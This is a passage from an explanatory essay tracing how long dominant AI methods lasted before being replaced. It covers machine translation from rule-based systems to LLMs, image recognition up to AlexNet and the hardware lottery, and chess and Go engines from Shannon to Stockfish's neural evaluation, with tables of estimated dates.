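Further rounds push that probability towards 100%. The program has learned a small dictionary without a linguist.

To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E with the largest value of P(F | E) × P(E), the same formula that IBM used for speech. For "maison bleue", the simplest model gives "house blue" and "blue house" the same P(F | E) because it ignores word order. The language model gives "blue house" a higher P(E) because it is far more common in English, so the program chooses "blue house".

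The first results were modest. Brown and colleagues limited their system to a vocabulary of 1,000 words and judged 48% of its 73 test translations acceptable. In tests for the Pentagon's research agency in 1992 and 1993, IBM's system produced more fluent English than SYSTRAN but conveyed less of the meaning. Most other areas of language processing had moved to statistics by then. IBM's group broke up in the mid-1990s, and other laboratories had no shared software for its models until a 1999 summer workshop produced some.

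Translating short sequences of words together made the method competitive. Translated word by word, "bien sûr" becomes "well sure", but a phrase-based system stores "of course" as the translation of the whole expression. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) found that sequences of up to three words gave most of the benefit, and that keeping only grammatically proper phrases made translations worse.

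A phrase-based system by Franz Och and Hermann Ney beat all competing research and commercial systems on Chinese–English in a 2002 evaluation run by the US standards institute, NIST. Google, which had hired Och, won the 2005 round. On Arabic–English its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, was 51, while SYSTRAN's was 11. These scores exaggerate the gap, because *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) showed that BLEU greatly underrated SYSTRAN compared with human judgments. Still, by October 2007 Google had replaced SYSTRAN's software, which it had been licensing for most of its languages, with its own statistical system.

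### Neural networks

In 2014 two papers proposed translating with a single neural network. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, by Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, described a network that compressed each sentence, whatever its length, into 8,000 numbers and generated the translation from them one word at a time. On English–French it scored 34.8 BLEU, against 33.3 for a standard phrase-based system and 37.0 for the best system of the day. Other networks with this fixed-length design did badly on long sentences, but this one, which read the source words in reverse order, did not. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, let the network look back at the relevant source words as it wrote each word of the translation. Transformers later relied on this mechanism, called attention.

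Every year since 2006, the organisers of WMT, a workshop that is now a conference, have given all entrants the same new texts to translate and had people judge the results. According to Koehn's 2017 survey, *Neural Machine Translation*, the only purely neural entry in 2015 was competitive but behind the best statistical systems. A neural system won for almost every language pair in 2016, and almost all entries in 2017 were neural. The University of Edinburgh's 2016 entries owed much of their success to splitting rare words into pieces and to creating extra training data by machine-translating text from the target language back into the source language.

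Google switched its Chinese–English service to a neural system in September 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al., 2016) reported that the new system cut errors by 60% on average. This figure comes from ratings of translation quality, not a count of mistakes. Bilingual raters scored translations of isolated sentences from 0 to 6. For Chinese into English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system closed about 60% of the gap between the old one and people. That is a large gain, but the test didn't measure how well the system translated long documents, where sentences depend on one another.

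### General-purpose LLMs

These neural systems learned from pairs of translated sentences and could only translate. LLMs learn to translate mostly as a by-product of predicting text in many languages. OpenAI's GPT-2 could already translate this way in 2019, but it scored only 11.5 BLEU on French–English.

Five years later, human judges at WMT put a general-purpose LLM, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". For the next round, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 language pairs. Most of the 36 submitted systems also used LLMs, usually ones the entrants had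 trained further on translation. The human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs.

That last result doesn't prove that the LLMs translate better than a good professional. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gives automatic rankings in which translations people wrote from scratch came thirteenth on average, while machine translations that people had corrected came first or second in every language pair. It seems that either human references vary a lot in quality or the automatic judge gives higher scores to polished text.

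The evidence used here for 2026 is weaker than for the two previous years because it comes from automatic scores rather than WMT's human judges. Zheng, Li and colleagues at Tencent, in *Hy-MT3* (2026), tested a large set of systems on WMT's 2026 texts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89 out of 100, and the best of three commercial translation services, Microsoft Translator, scored 67. Two LLMs did the scoring, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also the top-ranked translator. With a different LLM as judge, the gap shrank from 23 points to 15. Another reason for caution is that in 2025 a Tencent system came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with WMT's human judges.

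LLMs have not completely replaced older translation methods. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (2026) compared small LLMs that run on a user's own computer with dedicated neural systems. On a measure of overlap with human translations, the best LLM setting scored lower for every target language, although the difference for Spanish was not significant. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the 2026 conference programme, lists many entries built on LLMs, but also one that combines dictionaries and translation rules, 72 years after the Georgetown demonstration.

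This last change may not have been a replacement. Tencent's system is an LLM that its developers specialised for translation, and with the second judge it scored 81 on the 2026 texts, against 82 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The systems that lost were networks trained from the start on translated sentence pairs alone. If the method is defined as "neural translation", it has led since about 2017 and has not been replaced.

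### Are the tenures getting shorter?

The fall from 53 years to 10 remains large under any reasonable choice of dates. Counting only from SYSTRAN's first regular service in 1970, rule-based translation still lasted 37 years. But it lasted that long partly for reasons unrelated to the quality of its rules. ALPAC's report led to cuts in the funding that a rival would have needed, and the statistical method needed fast computers and large amounts of translated text in digital form. Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that translation might be treated as a kind of code-breaking, which is close to IBM's idea, but nobody could do much with the suggestion for forty years.

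The drop from 10 years to 8, however, would disappear if the start or end dates moved by a year or two. Under the broader definition, there is no drop. Neural translation has led for at least nine years, and if it still leads after 2027, it will have led for longer than statistical translation did.

Later changes were also smaller. The move to statistics discarded the hand-made dictionaries and grammars, along with most of the linguists' work. The move to neural networks discarded the phrase tables and the separate language model but kept the collections of translated sentences and the annual tests. The move to LLMs kept even the network design, since dedicated translation systems already used the transformer, and mainly changed the network's training data and size. If small changes come more often than large ones, this pattern would make each method last less time than the one before, even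 if the field never sped up.

Comparing changes of similar size is a rough way to separate the two explanations. In statistical translation, phrases replaced single words about 13 years after IBM's 1990 paper, while in neural translation, transformers replaced the earlier kind of network about four years after the 2014 papers. The shorter gap favours a real acceleration. But only a handful of laboratories worked on statistical translation in the 1990s, and far more worked on neural translation after 2014, so the comparison may only show that more people finish the same work sooner.

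Takeovers also shortened, from about five years to one, for practical reasons. Once most people translated through a website, a company could change the method for all of them by updating its own servers. Yearly contests also let every competitor see at the same time which method was ahead. Both conditions now hold for LLMs in general, so their successor is more likely to have a short takeover than a short gestation.

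Three or four changes are too few to establish a trend. Three durations can fall in six possible orders, so even with no trend they would come out longest to shortest one time in six. The last duration is also biased downwards by when we look, because a method that took over in 2017 and was replaced by 2026 cannot have lasted more than nine years. These cases do show that fifty years of dominance did not prevent rule-based translation from being replaced once a better method was ready, and that statistical translation went from winning almost everything at WMT to losing almost everything within about two years.

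### The four dates

Rule-based translation has no first clear win because it had no earlier machine method to beat. The range for statistical translation's first clear win starts in 2000, when the German speech-translation project Verbmobil found that its statistical component outperformed its other methods. The early date for the neural idea comes from small experiments in 1997. Using that date would lengthen the neural gestation from 2 years to 19. The LLM dates are the least settled because they rest on two or three years of results.

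| | Rules | Statistics | Dedicated neural networks | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core idea | 1949 | 1990 (1988–1990) | 2014 (1997–2014) | 2019 (2019–2020) |
| First clear win | none | 2002 (2000–2005) | 2016 (2015–2016) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Use in most leading systems | 1954 (1954–1970) | 2007 (2004–2009) | 2017 (2016–2018) | 2025 (2024–2026) |
| Most leading systems no longer use it | 2007 (2004–2009) | 2017 (2016–2018) | 2025 (2024–2026) | not yet |
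| **Gestation** | undefined | 12 years (10–17) | 2 years (1–19) | 5 years (3–6) |
| **Takeover** | undefined | 5 years (0–9) | 1 year (0–3) | 1 year (0–3) |
| **Tenure** | 53 years (34–55) | 10 years (7–14) | 8 years (6–10) | at least 1 year |

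## Image recognition and the long wait of neural networks

Deep neural networks won image recognition's main contest in 2012, displacing a method that had led for only about eight years. Most of the contest's entrants abandoned the displaced method within a year. People who say that AI replaces its methods slowly usually cite image recognition, because the networks' training algorithm was already 26 or 42 years old when they won, depending on whom one credits with it.

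### The ideas behind the winning network

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a neural network with one layer of adjustable weights. A single layer can learn only simple distinctions. Networks with several layers can learn more, but training them requires working out how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to an error in the network's output, which backpropagation does.

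For example, a network with two weights in a row, 0.5 and 3, multiplies its input by the first weight and the result by the second. An input of 2 gives an output of 3, but the right answer is 5.

1. The program starts at the output. The number reaching the second weight is 1, so a small increase in that weight raises the output by the same amount.
2. It then steps back to the first weight. A small increase there has six times as much effect on the output, because it gets multiplied by the input of 2 and by the second weight of 3.
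3. The program changes each weight in proportion to its effect, adding 0.24 to the first and 0.04 to the second. The output rises to about 4.5.

In a larger network, the calculation for each layer reuses the results from the layer after it. One backward pass gives the effect of every weight, and it takes about as much computation as running the network forwards once. Without this shortcut, a program would have to change one weight, rerun the network, and repeat this for every other weight. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, had 60 million weights, so it would have needed 60 million runs for each picture.

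Several people invented backpropagation. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) gives priority to Seppo Linnainmaa, whose 1970 master's thesis described the calculation, now called reverse-mode differentiation, without mentioning neural networks. Few neural network researchers could have learned it from the thesis, which was in Finnish, and according to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, his 1976 paper in English did not influence their work either. Paul Werbos discussed using the method for neural networks in 1974 but did not publish an application until 1981. David Rumelhart reinvented it in 1982, and his 1986 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces the essence of the method to before Linnainmaa, in control theory of about 1960.

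The other main ingredient was convolution. A unit connected to every pixel of a 200-by-200 photograph needs 40,000 weights, and learning to spot an ear in one corner doesn't help it spot one elsewhere. A convolutional network instead applies a small detector, perhaps five pixels by five with 25 weights, at every position. Between layers, the network often keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so moving the ear slightly makes little difference.

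Kunihiko Fukushima designed the neocognitron, the first deep network of this kind, in 1979, according to the Franklin Institute's *Kunihiko Fukushima*, and described it in English in 1980. He did not train it by backpropagation. Alex Waibel trained such a network by backpropagation for speech in 1987, and Yann LeCun's group did the same for images in 1989, with a network that read handwritten postcodes.

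| Idea | Year | Years until AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1958 | 54 |
| Reverse-mode differentiation | 1970 | 42 |
| Neocognitron | 1980 | 32 |
| Backpropagation becomes popular | 1986 | 26 |
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation on images | 1989 | 23 |

The last row is the best match for AlexNet, because no one had put all the main parts together for images until 1989. Counting from 1970 measures the time between a piece of mathematics and its most famous use, not how long a working method took to overtake its rivals. The popular rule of ten to thirty years fits a start in 1986 or 1989 but not one in 1970.

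### The incumbent: hand-designed features and support vector machines

In the 2000s, researchers designed the "features" that a program measured in a picture by hand. Only the classifier, which used those measurements to sort pictures into categories, learned from examples.

The best-known features were SIFT, which David Lowe published in 1999 and described fully in 2004. SIFT picks out distinctive spots in a picture and divides the area around each into a four-by-four grid. In each of the 16 squares it measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers per spot. These numbers change little if someone brightens or rotates the picture. HOG, from 2005, makes similar measurements over a regular grid and was popular for detecting pedestrians. Recognition programs then summarised the measurements from a picture in one long list of numbers.

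The usual classifier was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two categories with the widest possible gap on either side. The examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, fix its position, and slightly moving any other example doesn't change it. For 1,000 categories, a program can train 1,000 such machines, each separating one category from the rest, and choose the category whose machine gives the highest score.

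Researchers had good reasons to prefer support vector machines to neural networks at the time. A support vector machine looks for the widest gap between two classes, and that problem has a single best solution, whereas a neural network can end up with different weights each time it is trained, depending on the random numbers it starts from. Hinton said in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, that support vector machines needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory.

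### The contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million labelled pictures that its creators released in 2009. An annual contest began the next year, using 1,000 of its categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Each program made five guesses per test picture, and its error was the share of pictures for which none of the five was right. The organisers' history of the contest, Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, gives the results up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later ones:

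| Year | Winner | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | hand-designed features, support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | deep convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | deep convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | deep convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | deep convolutional network | 3.57% |
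| 2017 | SENet | deep convolutional network | 2.25% |

A trained person gets about 5% wrong. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. (AlexNet's often-quoted 15.3% comes from a version with extra training data.) The older method had also stopped improving, since its best entry in 2012 did no better than the 2011 winner, although some categories had changed between the two years. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) reports that training took five to six days on two graphics cards, of a model that gamers could also buy.

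One of the six teams listed for 2012 used a deep network. In 2013 there were 24 teams, and the "vast majority" of entries used one. In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. Many of the same people competed across these years. Oxford's group, for example, entered SIFT features and a support vector machine in 2012 and came second with a deep convolutional network in 2014.

Object detection, in which a program must also locate each object, changed more slowly. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the winner of the 2013 detection contest still relied on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to adjust its scores.

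### What caused the wait?

Most of the testimony on this question comes from people who built the winning networks or had long believed in them. They have an interest in saying the idea was right all along and only the equipment was missing, but some of their claims can be checked.

**Computation.** Jeff Dean, who later led much of Google's AI work, wrote an undergraduate thesis on neural networks in 1990. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, he recalls expecting that 64 processors instead of one would be enough for more interesting problems, but he now thinks the field needed about a million times more computing power. Hinton said in the 2012 lecture that the computers had been thousands of times too slow, but in his 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, he put the figure in the millions. These are guesses made in hindsight, but even the lowest would explain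 a long delay. On computers a thousand times slower, AlexNet's five to six days of training would have taken about fifteen years.

**Labelled data.** Before ImageNet, recognition datasets had thousands of pictures and dozens of categories, according to *Academic competitions* (2023). ImageNet's creators found pictures through internet search engines and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to check the labels, which nobody could have done in 1989. Deep networks won the ImageNet contest only two years after it made the data available.

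**Training tricks.** Hinton's slides add that researchers set the starting weights badly and used the wrong kind of unit. The usual unit had an S-shaped output curve whose slope is never more than 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, so after ten layers the signal can shrink to less than a millionth of its size, unless large weights make up for it. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Their slope is 1 whenever they are active, so the signal does not shrink in this way. Fukushima had used such units in 1969, long before most researchers adopted them.

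In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested how much the tricks helped by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network. The original took three days to train on a workstation, and his copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop. LeCun's data are lost, so Karpathy used similar images of digits, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing.

| Version | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| 1989 design | 82 |
| With modern training methods | 32 |
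| With seven times as much data | 54 |
| With both | 24 |

On this small task, modern methods helped more than the extra data. Karpathy found that further large gains would have needed a bigger network, which 1989 computers could not have trained in a reasonable time. He could also try a new idea every few minutes, while LeCun's group waited days for each result, so slow computers probably delayed the discovery of the modern methods too.

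A 2010 result from Schmidhuber's own laboratory is further evidence that computation mattered more than tricks. He points out in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that plain backpropagation on a graphics card set a record for recognising handwritten digits, without the newer training methods that others had credited with reviving the field.

According to MIT Technology Review, AI researchers had largely dismissed neural networks as a dead end by the 1980s. In an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton called the environment for deep learning "fairly hostile until quite recently" and said that funding for small meetings had helped the remaining researchers share unpublished ideas. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper from LeCun's group on the grounds that it used neural networks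 and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

Such treatment must have left fewer people working on the problem, and with more of them the win might have come a few years earlier. But it can't explain most of the wait. The same networks could already read cheques in the 1990s, because the images were small enough for a modest network. They didn't spread to photographs, which needed far more data and computation. Researchers also changed their minds within a year or two of seeing a clear result.

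### Hooker's hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) offers a more specific explanation for the wait than slow computers. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software that happen to be available, rather than because it is better than its rivals. A good idea can lose for decades because it needs a kind of machine that nobody has built.

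Neural networks are her main example. She dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. The wait until 2012 would then be even longer, at 49 years. For most of that time researchers used CPUs, general-purpose processors that handle many kinds of instruction but carry out few of them at once. A neural network repeats the same simple operation an enormous number of times. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units takes a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. A graphics processor (GPU) can do thousands of these at once because it was built for similar work, computing the colours of pixels for video games and animation. Researchers began using GPUs for neural networks only in the 2000s.

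Hooker illustrates the difference with two projects. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. In 2013 another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

She makes a similar case about software. AI researchers mostly worked in Lisp and Prolog until the early 1990s. Those languages suited the logical rules of expert systems but were awkward for neural networks. Good tools for building networks appeared only in the 2000s. Dean agrees that later open-source packages were critical, because they let researchers try ideas quickly and build on each other's work.

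Part of the delay may have come from having the wrong kind of chip, rather than from chips being too slow in general. Dean reports that GPUs sped up one neural network algorithm nearly 20 times in 2004 and some other learning algorithms by as much as 72.6 times in 2008. If computing power for a given price doubled every two years, a 70-fold speedup is worth about twelve years of progress. On this rough estimate, a GPU-like chip in the 1980s might have brought the win forward by about a decade. It would not have removed the wait, because a 70-fold speedup is far too small to make up Dean's million-fold shortfall.

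Hooker thinks the problem is getting worse because manufacturers now design chips specifically for the large matrix multiplications in today's neural networks. She estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so companies have little reason to build one for an unproven idea. Her example is capsule networks, which Hinton and colleagues designed to better track how the parts of an object fit together. These networks run reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and other AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, a possible alternative to the transformer.

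The weakness of the argument is that nobody can observe which methods would have won on different hardware. Capsule networks may have stayed marginal because they were slow, or because they were not much better than convolutional networks. Neural networks are a more convincing case because the same idea first failed and then succeeded, and researchers could measure how much of the difference was due to the new chips.

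### Which delays could happen again?

| Cause of the wait | What has changed | When it could recur |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computation | GPUs and specialised chips are widely available | The method runs badly on those chips, or needs far more computation than today's methods |
| Too little data | Large collections of pictures and text exist | The method learns from something nobody has collected |
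| Missing tricks | Standard software calculates the derivatives, and small experiments take minutes | The method differs enough from today's networks to need tricks of its own |
| Disfavour | Shared tests make a clear win hard to ignore | The method does worse than the incumbent for its first several years |

A successor that is itself a neural network and relies on matrix multiplication would mostly avoid the first three delays, but one unlike today's networks could face all four. A 23-year wait is therefore poor evidence about a new design within deep learning and better evidence about a replacement for deep learning.

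In either case, the delay most likely to recur is the one that comes from a method being out of favour with researchers. Shared tests helped AlexNet only once it could win one, and reviewers in 2005 had no such result for neural networks.

### The four dates

| Event | Best estimate | Reasonable range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core idea | 1989 | 1970–1989 | The early date is Linnainmaa's thesis, the late one LeCun's network |
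| First clear win | 2012 | 2011–2012 | A GPU-trained network from Schmidhuber's group, DanNet, won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 |
| Use in most leading systems | 2013 | 2013–2014 | Object detection changed later than classification |
| Most leading systems no longer use it | not yet | | Image recognition still uses deep neural networks |

The best estimates are 23 years for gestation (range 22 to 42) and 1 year for takeover (range 1 to 3). Deep networks have had a tenure of at least 13 years so far. The tenure of convolutional networks may prove shorter, because transformers have competed with them in image recognition since about 2020.

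Hand-designed features and support vector machines, which neural networks replaced, led image recognition from about 2005 to 2013. The starting year is a rough judgement, but Lowe first published SIFT in 1999, so this period can hardly have been longer than fifteen years.

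## Chess and Go: one method kept for sixty years, another replaced in ten

Chess programs relied on one method for about sixty years, twice the upper limit of the popular rule. They searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions with a formula written by people. Neural networks replaced the formula in 2020, but the strongest program still searches in the old way. In Go, a method from 2006 lost its lead within ten years to a program that kept the older method's search.

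### How a program chooses a move

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon explained why no machine could calculate every possible continuation to the end of the game. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, and a game lasts about 40 moves on each side, which gives roughly 10<sup>120</sup> possible continuations. Checking them at a million a second would take more than 10<sup>90</sup> years. Shannon proposed that the machine look a few moves ahead and estimate which side is better off in the resulting positions.

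Shannon's evaluation function adds up each side's pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), takes off half a point for each weak pawn, such as an isolated one, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is one side's total minus the other's. Suppose White has a rook against Black's knight, with material otherwise equal, but White also has two more isolated pawns and ten fewer legal moves. White gains two points for the rook but loses one for the pawns and one for the moves, so the position scores as even.

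The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the move that leads to +1.

Alpha-beta pruning, which researchers knew by 1958, reaches the same answer with less work. Once the program has found that its first move guarantees +1, it starts checking replies to the second. If the first reply scores −7, the program can drop the second move at once, because the other replies can't make that move any better for White.

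BCS's *Computer chess* reports that a player has almost 36 moves to choose from on average, and that pruning cuts this to about six if the program always tries the best move first. Looking ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, then means examining about 60 million positions instead of 3.7 million billion. A program that examines 200 million positions a second would need a third of a second instead of seven months. Real programs save less, because they have to guess which move is best.

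### Deep Blue and its successors

The first program to play complete games of chess appeared in 1957. Some early programs examined only the moves that looked promising. Brute-force programs, which consider every legal move, began to dominate in the 1970s, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Like the earlier programs, they searched a tree of moves and scored the positions with a formula.

So did IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It used 480 special chess chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. Hsu (1999) estimated in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do one chip's work on a single position. In *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, Fogel, Hays and colleagues attributed fifty years of progress in computer chess mostly to faster hardware.

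Engines kept improving for two decades after that match with the same basic design. Programmers added terms for king safety and trapped pieces, tuned the weights automatically, and found more ways to skip unpromising moves. Others tried neural networks. NeuroChess used one to score positions in 1995 but won only 13% of its games against GnuChess, an ordinary program. Later attempts reached master and even grandmaster level, but the networks were too slow to compete with hand-written formulas.

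### Go: from random games to networks

The chess method worked badly in Go. A Go board has 361 points, so there are far more moves to consider than in chess. Nobody could write a good evaluation formula either, because a stone's value depends on the pattern around it, so counting stones is a poor way to judge who is winning. Beginners could beat the best programs of the 1980s and 1990s.

Monte Carlo tree search, which the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom described and named in 2006, plays many quick, largely random games ("play-outs") from the current position and counts the wins, so it doesn't need a formula. Suppose that after 100 play-outs move A has won 30 of 50, B 12 of 30 and C 6 of 20. The program starts most of its next games with A, but still tries C occasionally, because twenty games are weak evidence. It chooses replies to each move the same way, so the games gradually concentrate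 on good play by both sides.

Coulom's program Crazy Stone won a gold medal on a small board at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. By early 2009 GNU Go, about as strong as any program without Monte Carlo methods, was six or seven stones weaker than the top commercial programs, meaning it needed that many free stones at the start to make the game even. In 2012 a Monte Carlo program called Zen beat the professional Takemiya Masaki with a head start of four stones.

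On 23 March 2016 Zen beat another leading professional, Kobayashi Koichi, but still with a three-stone head start. Eight days earlier AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had completed a 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with no head start. It had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks. One network suggested moves worth trying, and another estimated who would win. The program combined that estimate with the results of its play-outs. Some of the people were the same too. Coulom had helped supervise the research of Aja Huang, a leading developer of AlphaGo. A 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the play-outs and learned without human games.

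### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind then applied the method to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) described AlphaZero, which started with random weights, was given only the rules, and learned by playing itself. Its search usually found better moves than its network suggested, so training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the game's result. The improved network then guided the next searches.

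AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. The same design learned shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, although *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 points on chess's Elo rating scale.

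Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the match conditions in a comment printed in full in Doggers's Chess.com report, *AlphaZero Chess*. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions. The version used was also a year old, had too little memory, and ran more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested. Romstad expected far more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura exaggerated when he complained that Stockfish was basically running on his laptop, but AlphaZero did have chips designed for neural networks.

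DeepMind repeated the match under better conditions (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores and, according to ChessBase, had 32 gigabytes of memory for storing positions, up from one. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. Draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had expected, and AlphaZero's lead shrank by about half, to about 50 Elo points. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish. The win was real, but the match still doesn't show how much of the lead came from the method and how much from the chips.

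### Stockfish takes over the network

AlphaZero's design did not replace the older one. In 2020 Stockfish 11, which still used a hand-written evaluation function, beat Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, in a major engine championship (Chess for All Ages, 2020).

On 6 August that year, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network of a kind first used in shogi. Most chess moves change only two squares, so the engine recalculates only the affected parts of the network, which is fast enough for an ordinary processor. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network was trained on scores that a moderately deep search had given millions of positions. In a test of 60,000 games against the old version, the new one won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*,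 reported that the new version examined only half as many positions per second as the old one.

Stockfish showed that alpha-beta search could work very well with a neural network if the network was fast enough. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind had suggested that networks were better suited to Monte Carlo search, because it averages many evaluations and the network's errors tend to cancel out, while alpha-beta can carry the largest error through to the final choice.

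Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo points weaker, according to *SF wiki exploration*. The training process for Stockfish 18 can use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. The developers say the latest version, Stockfish 19, still consistently wins engine championships. Stockfish stayed on top by adopting Leela's main advantage and then training on Leela's evaluations.

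### What this means for dating

Hand-written evaluation was the standard method in chess by about 1958 and lasted until 2020, 32 years beyond a thirty-year limit. It lasted through a large rise in computing power because faster machines improved it too.

The other difficulty is that a new method may include the old one as a component, as AlphaGo did in Go, or be added to it, as happened with Stockfish. The date of the replacement then depends on which component one follows, as it does with the hybrid speech recognisers of 2012. If a successor to LLMs keeps an LLM as a component, human-level AI could arrive while most leading systems still contain one. Even a correct forecast of how long LLMs will remain in use would then give the wrong date for human-level AI.

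### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers a general explanation for these replacements in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first but eventually stops improving them. General methods that can use more computation, chiefly search and learning, then overtake these programs as computation gets cheaper. In chess, many researchers wanted programs that understood the game as people do, and were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov. Go followed the same course about twenty years later. Sutton sees the same pattern in speech recognition, where hidden Markov models and then deep learning took over, and in computer vision, where SIFT was replaced.

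If he is right, how long a method lasts depends on the price of computation, and methods have no fixed lifespan in years. Suppose a general method needs 1,000 times more computation than researchers can afford, which is about ten doublings. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the existing method lasts about twenty more years, or ten if it doubles every year. A laboratory that spends 32 times as much needs five fewer doublings, which at the slower rate cuts its wait from twenty years to ten. The old range of ten to thirty years would then partly reflect how fast chips improved and how little anyone spent on AI.

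This applies most directly to methods that depend on human knowledge. LLMs are general learners that improve with more computation, so cheaper chips will improve them as well as competing methods. We therefore can't use the lesson to predict when LLMs will be replaced.

Sutton's summary also simplifies the chess evidence. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, credited its success partly to a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The last two versions of Stockfish gained strength partly from new human-designed inputs that represent threatened pieces and pairs of pawns, so human knowledge can evidently still help a system that mostly learns for itself.

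A more serious objection is that chess and Go are unusually favourable problems. The rules are exact, a program can play itself 44 million times in nine hours, and every game ends with a certain result. Drug trials cannot be repeated anywhere near that fast. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning, but asks how wide a range of problems suits this approach. Where real-world data or a reliable way to score an answer is scarce, cheaper computation may not bring a replacement any closer. Even in image recognition, one of Sutton's examples, researchers had to wait for ImageNet's labelled pictures as well as for faster chips.

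### The four dates

| | Chess: hand-written evaluation | Chess: neural evaluation | Go: Monte Carlo play-outs | Go: neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core idea | 1950 | 1995 (1995–2016) | 2006 (1993–2006) | 2014 (1994–2014) |
| First clear win | none | 2017 (2017–2018) | 2006 (2006–2007) | 2015 (2015–2016) |
| Use in most leading systems | 1958 (1957–1977) | 2020 (2020–2021) | 2008 (2007–2009) | 2017 (2016–2018) |
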